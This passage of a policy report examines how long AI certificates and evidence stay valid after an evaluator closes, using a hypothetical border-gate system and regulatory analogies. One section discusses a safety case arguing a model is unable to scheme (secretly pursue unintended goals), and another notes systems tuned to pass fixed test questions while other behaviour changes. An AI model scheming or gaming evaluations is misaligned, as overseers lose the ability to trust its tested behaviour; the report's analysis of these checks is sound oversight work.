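The applicant loses the old approval unless it can prove that the approval still applies. Under DO-330, the size of a change matters less than whether it affects the connection between what the tool produces and what the certification is supposed to ensure. This approach is better than R-BED's default table in one important case. If the border developer lowers the gates' matching score from 0.80 to 0.78, it might call the change a patch, which would need only a review under R-BED. But the change directly affects how many impostors get through, so by DO-330's logic the system needs a new test.

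DO-330's record in aviation doesn't show that it would work for AI. Zietsman proposes applying its logic only to the written instructions and policies that govern an AI system, and accepts that aviation's methods don't work for the systems themselves because their behavior is not fully predictable. Zietsman also promotes a framework for writing such documents, and so has a stake in the comparison. An impact analysis is harder for a neural network than for ordinary software, because retraining can change the network's answers to inputs that seem unrelated to the new training data.

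### Setting a minimum level of confidence

A different approach is to let confidence in the evidence fall over time and to retest when it gets too low. Srivastava and Sah (2026), in *The AI Evaluability Gap*, propose that an organization should act only while its confidence that the decision is justified stays above a threshold, τ, chosen in advance. The threshold should be higher where a mistake would do more harm. They illustrate the decline with the formula

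C(t) = C₀ × e^(−λt),

where C₀ is the confidence right after the test, t is the time since then and λ is the rate of decay.

The border agency could express its confidence in the old results as a probability. Suppose it starts at 96%, the figure for a pass from a sound evaluator, and sets the threshold for retesting at 80%. A loss of 15% every three months corresponds to a λ of about 0.054 per month, so confidence reaches the threshold after ln(0.96 ÷ 0.80) ÷ 0.054 ≈ 3.4 months. But nothing happens to the gates at that point. If only updates matter, confidence drops to 82% at month 3 and 69% at month 6, so the agency would need a new test when the second update arrives. Srivastava and Sah acknowledge that real decay is often sudden and that the curve is only an illustration.

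Another problem is that the formula falls toward zero, although Srivastava and Sah write elsewhere in the paper that confidence should fall back to what it would be with no evidence, which is 70% in the example. If confidence decays from 96% toward 70% at the same rate, it takes about 18 months to reach 80%, instead of 3.4. The choice of formula therefore matters more than fine-tuning the threshold, but no measurements yet show which formula is right.

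Fixing a threshold before the test is still useful, because an agency that chooses one after the evaluator has closed will be tempted to pick one that the old certificate meets. The paper is also right that evidence can expire even if the system hasn't changed. A register of components could miss this unless it also has review dates.

### How long a safety case lasts

For the most capable AI models, the evidence may be a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Google DeepMind published one for Gemini 2.5 Pro, arguing that the model lacked the ability to cause severe harm by "scheming", which means secretly pursuing goals its developers did not intend. The argument relied on tests showing that the model was not good enough at acting unnoticed or understanding its own situation.

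*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Bloomfield et al., 2026) examines how long the safety case would remain valid. DeepMind assumed in the model's documentation that if a model stayed below an alert threshold, no model developed before the next regular test would reach the critical level of ability the threshold is meant to warn about. The reviewers objected that DeepMind would meanwhile be working to improve many of the abilities whose absence made the model safe. Planning and understanding what other people think make an assistant both more useful and better at deceiving people.

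The border system's certificate, which rests on an error rate, becomes wrong if an update makes the system worse at its job, whereas a safety case based on inability becomes wrong if an update makes the model better. Given how quickly models improved during 2026, a developer would be unwise to assume that such a case will still hold after even one major release.

The reviewers wanted a safety case to specify what observed behavior would make it invalid. They also recommended reassessment after model updates, jumps in ability, wider use or news of new threats. These recommendations come from one review, and nobody has yet shown that following them would reveal an expired safety case in time. The review also shows how hard it is to keep up. Six people worked on it for about one day a week over three months, long enough for the border system to receive another update. They had little contact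 with DeepMind and couldn't tell whether the company had used the safety case to decide on releasing the model or had published it only as research.

### Detecting a change and identifying the version

A trigger is useful only if somebody notices the change. Abraham and Bucknall propose three kinds of trigger. A large shift in a model's abilities or refusals would require a full new evaluation. A measurable drift in its answers to a fixed set of questions would require updated documentation. A change to a component such as a filter or a prompt would require disclosure within a fixed time. Abraham and Bucknall present their numerical thresholds only as examples, and warn that companies could tune a system to do well on the fixed questions while its other behavior changes.

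*RADE* (2026) provides a simple way to measure drift. The tester gives the same requests to the old and new versions and calculates the share on which they make different decisions:

D = Pr[g_old(x) ≠ g_new(x)],

where g_old(x) and g_new(x) are the two versions' decisions on request x. A small D can still conceal a serious problem. Suppose the border agency keeps 10,000 pairs of photographs of different people, and the old version wrongly accepts 10 of them. The new version corrects 6 of those mistakes but wrongly accepts 40 new pairs. The two versions disagree on only 46 pairs, so D is 0.46%. But the rate of accepted impostors has risen from 0.10% to 0.44%, which is far above the limit of 1 in 1,000. D is useful mainly for finding the 46 cases that someone should look at.

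The agency has to know which version of the system it has before it can compare versions. This is often impossible when the AI service runs on the developer's own computers. Abraham and Bucknall examined nine companies that sell access to their models. Seven published numerical safety results, but none of the nine gave outsiders a way to confirm that the model answering their requests was the one described in the published safety evaluation. A model's name may not identify the version either, since DeepSeek kept the name "deepseek-chat" through ten releases in nineteen months. Six of the nine companies also had contract terms that ban or could discourage independent testing.

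The border agency could ask its developer to identify each version of the software by a hash, a short code calculated from the version's contents that changes whenever they do. Replicate, a company that runs other developers' models, does this for the models it runs. The agency could then compare the hash of the software in its gates with the one in the evaluator's report. The comparison would show whether the report covers the software now running, but not whether a new version is safe. If the evaluator never recorded a hash, the agency has to rely on the developer's update log, and it should ask for a copy while the people who wrote it still remember what they changed.

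## Deciding whether the system can stay in use

At month 10, the border agency may know that its certificate is in doubt and that the old results only loosely describe the current gates. It still has to decide whether travellers can use the gates the next morning. The certificate's validity is a matter of law and paperwork, and it doesn't settle whether the gates behave safely. Most of the medicines in the GVK and Synapse cases lost the evidence behind their approval, yet EMA found no sign that they had harmed anyone. The French company PIP, by contrast, sold defective breast implants under certificates that were formally in order.

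If the law requires a certificate to use the gates, the agency may have to switch them off even if they work well. Otherwise, it should decide based on how dangerous it would be to keep using them.

### How the FDA grades a hazard

A recall is the removal or correction of a product already in use because it is hazardous or breaks the law. FDA's definition, in the US government's online collection of regulations (eCFR), is narrower. It covers only products that FDA considers in violation of the laws it administers and against which it is ready to take legal action, such as seizure. FDA uses the term "market withdrawal" when a company takes back a product over a minor violation or no violation.

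A committee of FDA scientists evaluates the hazard. According to FindLaw's *Health hazard evaluation and recall classification*, it must consider at least six things:

- whether the product has already caused disease or injury
- whether existing conditions could expose people or animals to a hazard
- which groups will be exposed, especially those at greatest risk
- how serious the hazard is
- how likely it is to occur
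- what the consequences would be, immediately and in the long run

The list does not include the state of the product's paperwork. The FDA then puts the recall in one of three classes. It has no authority over border gates, so the last column below is only an analogy.

| Class | FDA's criterion | A comparable fault in the border gates |
| --- | --- | --- |
| I | A reasonable probability of serious harm to health or death | A published trick lets almost any impostor through |
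| II | Possible temporary or reversible harm, or a remote probability of serious harm | The gates wrongly reject more travellers, who then queue at a manual desk |
| III | Harm to health is unlikely | The gates record the wrong software version but match faces correctly |

An evaluator's closure would belong in Class III at most, because it doesn't change how the gates match faces. If the evaluator was found to have skipped the impostor checks, the problem could belong in any of the three classes, depending on the results of a new check.

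A recalled product can sometimes stay where it is. FDA's definition of a recall covers correction as well as removal. Correction means repairing, modifying, adjusting, relabeling, destroying or inspecting a product without moving it. Inspection includes monitoring patients, so a recalled implant can stay in the body while doctors watch for problems. For the gates, a software patch or a new instruction not to use them outdoors would be a correction.

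The recall strategy includes the choice between correction and removal. According to the regulation reproduced by Chan Robles, the strategy has to consider the hazard evaluation, how easily people can identify the product, and how obvious the fault is to the consumer. The gates' fault is hard to notice because nobody complains when an impostor gets through.

### When a product-testing laboratory loses its standing

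The US Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC) has rules for a problem much like the border agency's. An accepted laboratory must test toys and other regulated children's products, but the manufacturer or importer issues the certificate based on those tests, so the certificate still has an issuer if the laboratory closes. CPSC's *Requirements Pertaining to Third Party Conformity Assessment Bodies* (2013) also states that a product must meet the safety rules "irrespective of certification", so a toy with too much lead is illegal even if its certificate is in order.

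Under the current 16 CFR part 1112, as reproduced on CustomsMobile, the US Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC) can suspend a laboratory for failing to cooperate with an investigation. It can withdraw its acceptance of a laboratory if someone has exerted undue influence on the laboratory or compromised its testing, or if the laboratory has broken the audit rules or other requirements. The laboratory generally has 30 days to respond to the first notice and can keep testing until CPSC issues a final one.

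CPSC can withdraw its acceptance of a laboratory immediately, while it investigates, if it has credible evidence that someone has compromised the tests and the laboratory tests products that would be imminently hazardous if they broke the rules. AI regulators could borrow this test, which is sensible because it takes account of both the doubt about the evidence and the harm a bad product could do. When CPSC proposed the power, it expected to use it rarely. But according to its register of inactive laboratories, it used the power against at least five laboratories between January and April 2026.

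Part 1112's withdrawal rules do not cover products that a manufacturer has already certified. Acceptance ends on the date of the final notice, which suggests that earlier tests still count. CPSC was stricter in January 2026, when it withdrew four Chinese laboratories for faults that included falsifying reports, concealing a loss of accreditation and passing furniture that later failed a tip-over test. CPSC (2026) announced that it no longer accepted their certifications and that companies relying on them needed new tests before importing or selling regulated products.

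The effect on a product depends on where it is. Bath seats in a warehouse can't go on sale until another laboratory has tested them. The announcement did not order a recall of bath seats already in people's homes, though CPSC could still act against any that turned out to be dangerous. This division is reasonable because a retailer loses some sales while it waits for a test, whereas recalling every product that a laboratory ever passed would take many sound ones away from their owners. But a parent who already owns an unsafe bath seat gets no protection until somebody tests that model.

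The strict approach is easiest to defend when the laboratory has cheated. CPSC holds that any undue influence on a laboratory's results calls all of its results into question. The retesting requirement named only the four laboratories, and the register has no similar instruction for those that simply closed or left the program.

A loss can also take months or years to appear in the register, so a buyer who checks it may find nothing wrong. One laboratory closed in spring 2024 but stayed on the list of active laboratories for about 18 months. A Chinese government body penalized another in June 2021, partly for issuing false test reports, but CPSC did not withdraw its acceptance of that laboratory until December 2023.

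### A valid certificate on a defective product

Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) sold breast implants around the world for almost two decades. Its notified body was TÜV Rheinland, a German testing company. According to TÜV Rheinland's *Decisions of the French Supreme Court in the PIP breast implant case* (2023), the company's role was to verify PIP's procedures, not to test the finished implants. PIP gave the auditors design files, batch records and manufacturing instructions indicating that it used the silicone gel it had declared. But at least some of the time it filled implants with a different gel, and it hid all evidence of the other raw materials. Reuters described the substitute as low-grade industrial silicone passed off as a much more expensive medical product.

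The fraud came to light in late March 2010, and TÜV Rheinland suspended PIP's certificates. Women who already had the implants still had to decide whether to have them removed. Removal carried the risks of surgery, but without it they would be living with a gel that no one had approved for use in the body. Regulators advising them had to weigh these risks, and the certificate didn't help them assess either one.

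The courts took much longer to decide whether the certifier was liable. A French court held TÜV Rheinland liable in 2013 and ordered it to pay millions of euros to victims and distributors. An appeals court cleared it in July 2015, so hundreds of women had to repay their damages, according to Medical Xpress' *Court clears German safety body in breast implant scare* (2015). France's highest court overturned that ruling in October 2018 and ordered a new hearing. In a separate case, a court in Toulon awarded each plaintiff €3,000, according to Medical Brief's *German agency must pay up for faulty breast implants*. For 20,000 victims, that comes to €60 million, which matches the provisional payment reported by Medical Xpress (2018).

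In February 2021, appeal judges in Aix-en-Provence also awarded €3,000 to each plaintiff in a case brought by more than 13,000 women. DW's *PIP breast implants* (2021) reported their reasoning that TÜV Rheinland should have noticed an "obvious discrepancy" between the amount of gel PIP bought from its only authorized supplier and the number of implants it made. Other appeal courts reached very different decisions that year. In May 2023, France's highest court overturned all or part of the judgments from three of them and sent the case to Lyon.

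TÜV Rheinland has two good arguments. It maintains that the fraud was undetectable, and the criminal courts treated it as one of PIP's victims. The EU's Court of Justice also ruled in 2017 that notified bodies have no general duty to make unannounced inspections, examine devices or go through a manufacturer's business records. But a certifier that was deceived may also have been careless. Bandon-Tourret and Clarac (2025), in *Product Liability and Safety 2025*, describe two French decisions from 2024 under which a certifier can be liable if it should have made unannounced inspections, or inspections prompted by the facts, that could have exposed the defect. Liability for failing to make the second kind of inspection fits the EU ruling well, because a certifier with no general duty to inspect can still have a duty to do so when something looks wrong.

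An AI auditor who sees only what the developer prepares could miss the same kind of substitution. Comparing the software in the gates with the version in the test report, using a record that the developer doesn't control, is the equivalent of counting the gel. An agency also shouldn't keep a doubtful system running in the hope that the evaluator will pay for any harm. French courts were still ruling on PIP 14 years after the fraud came to light, and an evaluator that has closed may have no money left.

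### From closer monitoring to suspension

The least disruptive choice is to keep the gates running and monitor them more closely, with officers stopping a few travellers for a second check. The monitoring has to be able to detect accepted impostors, which ordinary statistics on queues and rejections can't reveal. The agency could test for this by sending its own staff through with other people's passports. If the gates accepted 1% of impostors, the chance that all 300 of 300 staff attempts would be rejected is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%, so 300 rejections in a row are fairly good evidence that the rate is below 1%. Checking the certificate's limit of 1 in 1,000 the same way would take about 3,000 attempts, so a small trial can uncover a gross failure but can't replace the lost certificate.

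Freezing the version stops new updates from making the old results more out of date. Manufacturers of children's products have a similar reason to leave a design alone. Under CPSC's *Material Change Testing*, they must have a product retested and issue a new certificate after any change that could affect compliance. But a freeze at the gates would deny travellers improvements, such as a fix for a group the system rejects too often. It would also leave known security holes open unless it allowed urgent fixes, and it wouldn't correct faults that earlier updates introduced.

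The agency could instead return to the version that the evaluator tested at month 0. The system would then match the report, but it would lose three updates, including any security fixes, and attackers have had ten months to learn about the old weaknesses. The month-0 version also may not work with newer cameras or passport readers. If the doubt concerns the original test, going back would help very little, because the evidence for that version is no better than the evidence for the current one.

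Restricting the system keeps the uses with the best evidence. If the evaluator tested only under indoor lighting, the agency could close the gates at the outdoor ferry terminal and keep those at the airport. The burden would fall entirely on ferry passengers. Restricting other systems can remove the one function that some people need. If a company turned off live captions in its meeting software and kept the written summaries, most employees would hardly notice, but a deaf employee could no longer follow the meeting.

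Suspending the system replaces its risk with the risk of whatever people use instead. If 10,000 travellers a day use the gates and an officer can check 60 an hour, the manual desks need about 167 extra officer-hours a day, or 21 eight-hour shifts. An agency without enough officers to cover those shifts gets long queues and tired officers, who make more mistakes.

Suspension may also let more impostors through. The numbers below are assumptions, except for the certificate's limit, and an agency would need to measure its officers' real error rate.

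| Who checks the passports | Impostors accepted per 1,000 attempts |
| --- | --- |
| Gates that just meet the certificate's limit | 1 |
| Gates after an update that broke the limit | 4.4 |
| Officers at a manual desk | 50 |
| Gates, when impostors have a working attack | 500 |

Gates that exceed the certificate's limit by a factor of four would still be about eleven times better than the desk. Suppose the agency puts the probability that impostors have a working attack at *p*, and assumes that the gates otherwise meet the limit. The expected number of impostors accepted is then 1 × (1 − *p*) + 500 × *p*, which equals the desk's 50 when *p* is about 10%. Suspending the gates makes the border more secure only if *p* is higher than that. The agency should be more cautious than this calculation suggests if news of an attack gets out, because more impostors will try the gates once they hear of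 it.

When people can easily do without a system, a small probability of serious harm is enough to justify suspending it. If an AI toy's certificate is in doubt, for example, no manual service can replace the toy, but a child who loses it for a month can play with something else.

### Hosted models and released weights

The operator's options also depend on who holds the software. A developer that runs a model on its own computers can recall it from every customer within minutes, or replace it with an older version. But customers may be unable to freeze the version they depend on, since the developer can retire it, as OpenAI did partway through the study of age checks. A customer who wants to be able to freeze a system should have the developer promise in the contract to keep a tested version available for some months.

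Once a developer releases a model's weights, anyone can copy them, and the developer can't take the copies back. It can publish a warning and a corrected version, and stop distributing the old one. But it usually has no list of the people running the model, much as FDA could not tell from its own records which drugs relied on Cetero. FDA expects a recall strategy to cover how far the recall should reach, whether the public needs a warning, and how to check that the recall worked. With released weights, the developer has to rely mainly on the public warning, and nobody can check more than a fraction of the copies.

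An organization that runs released weights itself can still freeze its copy, or return to an older one, even if both the developer and the evaluator have gone. The border gates are an intermediate case, because the agency has the software on its own machines but needs the developer to fix it. If a model could help someone do serious damage, the developer should resolve doubts about the evaluator before publishing the weights, because a recall after release offers very little protection.

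### Waymo's freeway restriction

A regulator can restrict an AI system without withdrawing it. On November 11, 2026, for example, California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) added a freeway restriction to the permit of Waymo, a driverless taxi company. The DMV found that Waymo's driverless freeway operations were "an imminent hazard to public safety" (Potter, *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*). Waymo's cars had repeatedly driven into construction zones. One had also tried to pass a Highway Patrol vehicle that was slowing traffic (Campbell, 2026, *Waymo is pausing all freeway rides*).

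The restriction covers driverless rides and driverless testing on freeways statewide. Waymo said it would continue testing with trained specialists, according to EconoTimes' *Waymo Pauses Commercial Freeway Rides After California DMV Restriction* (2026). This testing gives the company a way to gather evidence for lifting the restriction, which would have been much harder under a ban on all testing.

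Waymo then paused its freeway rides everywhere else. It had offered them in five of its 13 operating areas, including Phoenix, Miami and Austin, according to Aguilar Prieto (2026), in *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*. California had no power over rides in those cities, but a fault in how the cars handle construction zones probably affects them in other states too. If a regulator has restricted a system elsewhere, a buyer should likewise ask whether their own version runs the same software.

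The restriction applies only to freeways, so Waymo could keep running its cars on city streets. If Waymo took all its cars off the road, many passengers would go by ordinary car instead, so the effect on injuries depends on how Waymo's cars compare with human drivers. The incidents in construction zones don't show which is safer overall, but they are a good reason for a limit on freeways.

A restriction is also useful while a developer is still working on a fix. Until the fix exists, the company must either accept the risk or limit where or how people use the product.

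No evaluator disappeared in this case, and the DMV had evidence from actual incidents. An agency that has lost its evaluator will usually have less evidence and may not know which use to restrict. Waymo can also enforce the limit by choosing its cars' routes. A company that sells a general-purpose chatbot can tell customers not to use it for medical advice, but many will still ask it for medical advice.

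### What to do with the border gates

The table gives a starting point for the hypothetical agency at month 10. It assumes that the law still allows the gates to operate, and that manual desks are available but using them would cause long queues.

| What the agency knows | Starting choice | When to change it | Main cost to travellers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The evaluator closed, and nothing suggests bad work | Keep the gates running, freeze the version except for urgent security fixes, and have staff test them as impostors | Restrict or suspend if the staff tests reveal a gross failure | Delayed improvements |
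| The evaluator lost its accreditation for a reason unrelated to its testing | The same as for a closure | The same as for a closure | Delayed improvements |
| The evaluator lost its accreditation, and the reason is unknown or casts doubt on its independence | Freeze the version, close the outdoor gates, and have officers recheck a sample of travellers | Relax the limits if a second evaluator passes the system | Queues at the ferry terminal and some second checks |
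| The evaluator did deficient work, but only on the updates at months 3, 6 and 9 | Return to the month-0 version if it can run safely with the latest security fixes | Otherwise freeze the current version and recheck a sample | Loss of the improvements since month 0 |
| The evaluator did deficient work on the original test | Keep only gates where an officer also compares each face with the passport | Suspend if there are too few officers and the gates may be worse than a manual desk | Longer queues everywhere |
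| Impostors have a working attack, whatever happened to the evaluator | Suspend the gates it works on | Reopen them once a fix has passed a test against that attack | Long queues at those gates |

If the agency knows only that the evaluator's telephone line is dead and that there is a notice on its website, the third row of the table applies. The agency should freeze the system at its current version that day, since this has almost no effect on travellers and is easy to reverse. Once it learns why the evaluator disappeared, it may be able to reopen the ferry terminal.

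## Setting the length of the grace period

If the border agency keeps its gates running at month 10, someone has to set a grace period, the limited time for which an orphaned certificate stays valid while a successor evaluator reassesses the system. Existing rules range from no grace period to the full time left on the certificate, which for the border gates would be 38 months.

### Keeping old certificates and barring new ones

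A website proves its identity to a browser with a digital certificate issued by a company called a certificate authority. In June 2024, Google announced that its Chrome browser would stop trusting new certificates from one authority, Entrust. Google's *Sustaining Digital Certificate Security* (2024) attributes the decision to six years of compliance failures and unmet promises to improve. Chrome blocks certificates that Entrust issued after November 11, 2024, but accepts older ones until they expire. Apple and Mozilla, which makes Firefox, chose cut-off dates later in November, according to DigiCert's *Entrust Distrust Banner*.

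A cut-off date works only if the authority can't backdate its certificates. Chrome therefore uses a timestamp from a public log. A regulator that wanted a cut-off for AI certificates would need something similar, such as a public register that records each certificate on the day it is issued.

This approach causes little disruption, but it lets people put off the change. Google acknowledged that a website could get a new Entrust certificate just before the cut-off and keep using it. However, DigiCert, a competitor that sells replacements, warned that Chrome stops trusting an old Entrust certificate if the website modifies or renews it, or changes its cryptographic key.

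That limit matters more for AI. A website's certificate confirms who is behind the site, so it stays true even if the owner rewrites every page. The border gates' certificate describes how software behaves, so any quarterly update could make it false. If an AI regulator let old certificates run until they expired, it should at least end them when the developer changes the system. The border certificate would then last until the update at month 12.

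Sometimes even a short grace period is too long. In 2011, browsers immediately stopped trusting DigiNotar, a Dutch certificate authority, because false certificates were already in use. A false certificate lets someone pass off a fake website as real, and blocking only new certificates would not stop people from using the false ones already issued.

If the agency knows when a fault began, as with the technician who left out the hardest photographs, it can backdate the cut-off. Without a reliable start date, it would have to guess which results to keep.

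### How the FCC treats untrusted laboratories

The US Federal Communications Commission (FCC) also tends to leave old approvals in place. Before a company can sell a phone or similar device in the United States, a laboratory generally has to test it, and a certification body has to review the results and approve it. The FCC's *Promoting the Integrity and Security of Telecommunications Certification Bodies* (2025) bars a laboratory or certification body from this process if a foreign adversary, or a company on one of several national-security lists, controls it or owns at least 10% of it. An organization under suspicion gets 30 days to respond. If a certification body loses its recognition, its past certifications stay valid unless the FCC specifically revokes them.

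This is reasonable if the only objection is to the owner, since a change in who the government trusts doesn't make an old measurement wrong. But the order also cites a Justice Department warning that compromised organizations could manipulate test results. That danger, if real, also applies to devices they have already approved.

Faked results need a different rule. In June 2026 the FCC began proceedings against SLG-CPC, a laboratory in Dongguan, China, that admitted submitting reports with data copied from other reports. The FCC's *In Latest 'Bad Labs' Move, Chairman Carr Announces Enforcement Action* (2026) lists 33 device IDs that apparently relied on identical test reports, often for different products. It proposes to withdraw the laboratory's recognition but includes no decision on the 33 approvals. Only barring the laboratory from future work would leave those devices on sale without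 a genuine test, so the FCC should at least require new tests.

The FCC's timetables also suggest that how many replacements are available matters more than how dangerous the old evaluators are. In 2025, the agency refused to give manufacturers an extended transition to find other laboratories and dismissed their concerns as speculative. By June 2026, it had denied or withdrawn recognition from 23 laboratories under the 2025 rules. In October 2026, it voted to stop recognizing every laboratory and certification body in China and other countries without a reciprocal agreement with the United States. This time it allowed just over two years, until December 1, 2028, according to Xinhua's *China urges U.S. to revoke FCC restrictions on China-based testing, certification bodies* (2026).

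According to *FCC Votes to Block Chinese Labs from Testing U.S. Equipment* (Neenan, 2026), the affected laboratories tested more than 82% of the new devices approved in 2025. The remaining laboratories therefore tested less than 18%, and to replace the affected ones they would have to do at least five and a half times as much work as they did in 2025 (1 ÷ 0.18 ≈ 5.6). Laboratories in the United States tested only about 4%, according to *FCC bans Chinese labs from testing US electronics* (ChinaTechNews.com, 2026).

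The FCC's chairman, Brendan Carr, warned that the Chinese laboratories could let insecure equipment into the country or steal designs. If he is right, two years is a long time to keep relying on them, and the most likely reason for allowing it is the shortage of other laboratories. The FCC's *Promoting the Integrity and Security of Telecommunications Certification Bodies* (2026) gives manufacturers a reason to move early by creating a faster review for some devices tested by a laboratory in the United States or a reciprocal country. China's commerce ministry objects that the ban will raise testing costs and delay products. The ministry is defending its own laboratories, but some delay is plausible because so much testing has to move.

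### Six months to transfer a certificate

The International Accreditation Forum, a worldwide association of accreditation bodies, sets a fixed period for management-system certificates, which cover how an organization manages an activity such as quality control. Under its *IAF Mandatory Document for the Transfer of Accredited Certification of Management Systems* (2023), known as MD 2, a client whose certifier has closed or no longer has a valid accreditation must complete its transfer to another certifier within six months, or before the certificate expires if that is sooner. After six months, the new certifier must treat the case as a new certification, according to Accredia (2017), the Italian accreditation body.

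Six months is realistic because the new certifier mainly reviews documents. It visits the client only if the review shows a need, such as a major failing that the client hasn't fixed, and the visit is not an audit. But if the old audit reports are unavailable, or the first certifier missed a scheduled audit, the client has to start again. A certifier that is running out of money may well miss audits before it closes, so some clients could lose the chance to transfer before they know anything is wrong.

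MD 2 should also cover accredited certificates under ISO/IEC 42001, the international standard for how organizations manage AI, although it doesn't name that standard. These certificates concern a company's procedures, such as who has to approve a model update. A successor can learn a lot about those procedures from documents, but not whether the update at month 9 made the border gates accept more impostors. A six-month transfer without new tests would therefore be a poor model for the gates' certificate.

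The rule also gives clients the same six months whether their certifier went bankrupt or lost its accreditation for bad work, although a suspended certificate can't move to a new certifier.

### Nine months if a successor takes responsibility

European law gives medical device certificates a grace period only if somebody takes over the evaluator's duties. Article 46 of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2017/745 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2017), known as the Medical Device Regulation, sets the terms, which closely resemble those in Article 36 of the AI Act. If a notified body closes, its certificates can last nine more months, provided that another notified body accepts responsibility in writing. The successor must complete a full assessment in that time. If the authorities withdraw the notified body's designation, the national authority must also confirm that the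 devices are safe. Unduly issued certificates get no grace period after a suspension or withdrawal.

Medical-device law limits the suspension of a notified body to one year, renewable once, whereas the AI Act sets no limit. Medical-device law is also slightly clearer about extensions after a withdrawal. The authority can grant "further periods of three months, which altogether shall not exceed twelve months". The twelve-month limit seems to apply only to the extensions, so a certificate could last 21 months in total. That gives some support to the longer reading of the AI Act's similar wording, although both laws require the successor to finish within 12 months of the withdrawal.

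| Rule | How long old certificates last | Main condition |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Chrome's action against Entrust | Until they expire | The website doesn't modify, rekey or renew the certificate |
| FCC rule when a certification body loses recognition | No new time limit | The FCC doesn't revoke the certification |
| MD 2, for management systems | Six months to transfer, or until expiry if sooner | The old certificate is valid and the audit reports are available |
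| Medical Device Regulation, after a closure | Nine months | Another notified body accepts responsibility |
| Medical Device Regulation, after a withdrawal | Nine months, with possible extensions | The same, and the authority confirms that the device is safe |

### When Europe ran short of medical-device evaluators

The EU had too few evaluators to meet a fixed deadline when its Medical Device Regulation replaced two older laws. Manufacturers needed new certificates for devices they were already selling, but by October 2022 only 36 evaluators, known as notified bodies, had been designated under the new law. They had received 8,120 applications and issued 1,990 certificates. More than 21,000 old certificates were due to expire between January 2023 and late May 2024, most of them in the last five months of that period. One projection had the changeover finishing in December 2027, about three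 and a half years after the deadline.

The European Union responded by letting old certificates remain valid beyond the dates printed on them. According to *MDR Transition timelines extended FAQs* from BSI, a notified body, manufacturers got the extra time only if they applied for a new certificate and signed a written agreement by certain dates. This separated manufacturers who were waiting for a new certificate from those who hadn't applied for one. But a buyer such as a hospital could no longer tell from the date on a certificate whether it was still valid, and had to ask for proof that the manufacturer had met the conditions.

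These certificates were expiring because the law had changed, and their evaluators had not necessarily disappeared. The shortage was also much larger than the loss of one AI evaluator would cause. But the AI market has far fewer evaluators, so a single closure could create a similar problem on a smaller scale.

### Sixty certificates and five successors

Suppose an evaluator closes and leaves 60 orphaned certificates. Five other evaluators are qualified to take them over, and each can complete three extra reassessments per quarter, for a total of 15.

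| Grace period | Systems reassessed in time | Systems left without cover |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Six months | 30 | 30 |
| Nine months | 45 | 15 |
| Twelve months | 60 | 0 |

With a nine-month limit, 15 developers lose their certificates because of the queue, however good their systems are. The time needed to reassess everything is

3 months × number of certificates ÷ (number of successors × places per quarter),

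or 3 × 60 ÷ (5 × 3) = 12 months. If the successors spend the first quarter hiring staff and reading files, it takes 15 months, and a nine-month limit leaves 30 systems without cover.

The European rule for closures would require a successor to accept responsibility at the start of the grace period and finish a full assessment within nine months. Each of the five successors can finish only nine assessments in that time, so a careful one would accept nine developers and refuse the rest. The 15 developers left over would then lose their certification on the day the evaluator closed, instead of nine months later.

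The order in which successors reassess the systems also affects the expected harm. Suppose 15 of the 60 systems are high-risk, and each is expected to cause 10 units of harm a month until it is reassessed, compared with 1 unit for each of the others. If the successors take the systems in random order, the average wait is 7.5 months and the expected harm is 15 × 10 × 7.5 + 45 × 1 × 7.5 ≈ 1,463 units. If they take the high-risk systems first, the expected harm falls to 15 × 10 × 3 + 15 × 1 × (6 + 9 + 12) = 855 units, or 42% less. This takes no extra staff, but somebody needs the authority to set the order, because successors will otherwise probably start with whoever pays most.

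### The case for a short period

During the grace period, people use a system that no evaluator is checking. In the earlier calculation for the border gates, the chance that the tested claim still held fell from 61% at month 10 to 38% at month 19. A short grace period limits how far this chance can fall.

It also stops developers from putting off reassessment. Reassessment costs money and the system may fail, so a developer with a valid certificate has little reason to hurry. If all 60 developers in the example have twelve months but wait six before applying, the successors' first 30 places go unused. The successors can then reassess only 30 systems by the deadline, fewer than in a nine-month period in which everyone applies at once.

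But a regulator can deal with this delay without shortening the grace period for everyone, by requiring developers to apply early, as the European Union did for medical devices, and ending the grace period for those that don't. A developer that has applied on time can't speed up the queue, so a shorter deadline wouldn't improve its behavior.

### The case for a long period

When a deadline passes, people may lose a useful system and have to use something worse. Under the figures assumed earlier, for example, manual desks let through far more impostors than sound gates do.

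A tight deadline also puts pressure on successors to rush. To reassess all 60 systems in nine months, each of the five would have to take on four per quarter instead of three, with a quarter less staff time for each. The average wait would fall from 7.5 months to 6. Suppose, though, that the chance of mistakenly passing an unsafe system doubled from 10% to 20%. An unsafe system that passes stays in use for the life of its new certificate, assuming nobody discovers the fault earlier. Its expected time in use, in months, is

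average wait + chance of a mistaken pass × length of the new certificate.

| Length of the new certificate | Normal reviews over twelve months | Rushed reviews over nine months |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Four years | 7.5 + 0.10 × 48 = 12.3 months | 6 + 0.20 × 48 = 15.6 months |
| One year | 7.5 + 0.10 × 12 = 8.7 months | 6 + 0.20 × 12 = 8.4 months |

With these numbers, rushing the review does more harm than good if the new certificate lasts longer than 15 months. A regulator that can't extend the deadline could therefore accept quicker reviews but issue certificates that expire sooner. The doubling is an assumption, and an evaluator with good automated tests might lose much less accuracy.

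### What the length should depend on

The normal length of the grace period should depend on how many successors are available, because five evaluators cannot do the work of seven, whatever the deadline. A regulator can estimate the length from the number of certificates to be transferred and the number the successors can take on. It should publish one date for everyone, because buyers can plan around a single date much more easily than around 60 separate ones.

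The reason an evaluator disappeared should mainly determine whether a certificate gets a grace period at all. If the evaluator fabricated its test results, a grace period only prolongs reliance on a test that never took place. An ordinary closure gives no such reason to deny one. But the cause may take months to establish, and developers will argue for the most innocent explanation. The regulator can therefore start the normal period when the evaluator disappears and end it early for any certificate found to rest on bad work.

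Riskier systems should be reassessed sooner, but a shorter grace period achieves this only if a successor evaluator has room for them. Otherwise, the system is withdrawn when the deadline passes, which may be worse for the people who depend on it. It is better to put high-risk systems at the front of the queue and restrict their use in the meantime if the evidence is weak. If a system is too dangerous to run for even three months without an evaluator, the regulator should suspend it immediately.

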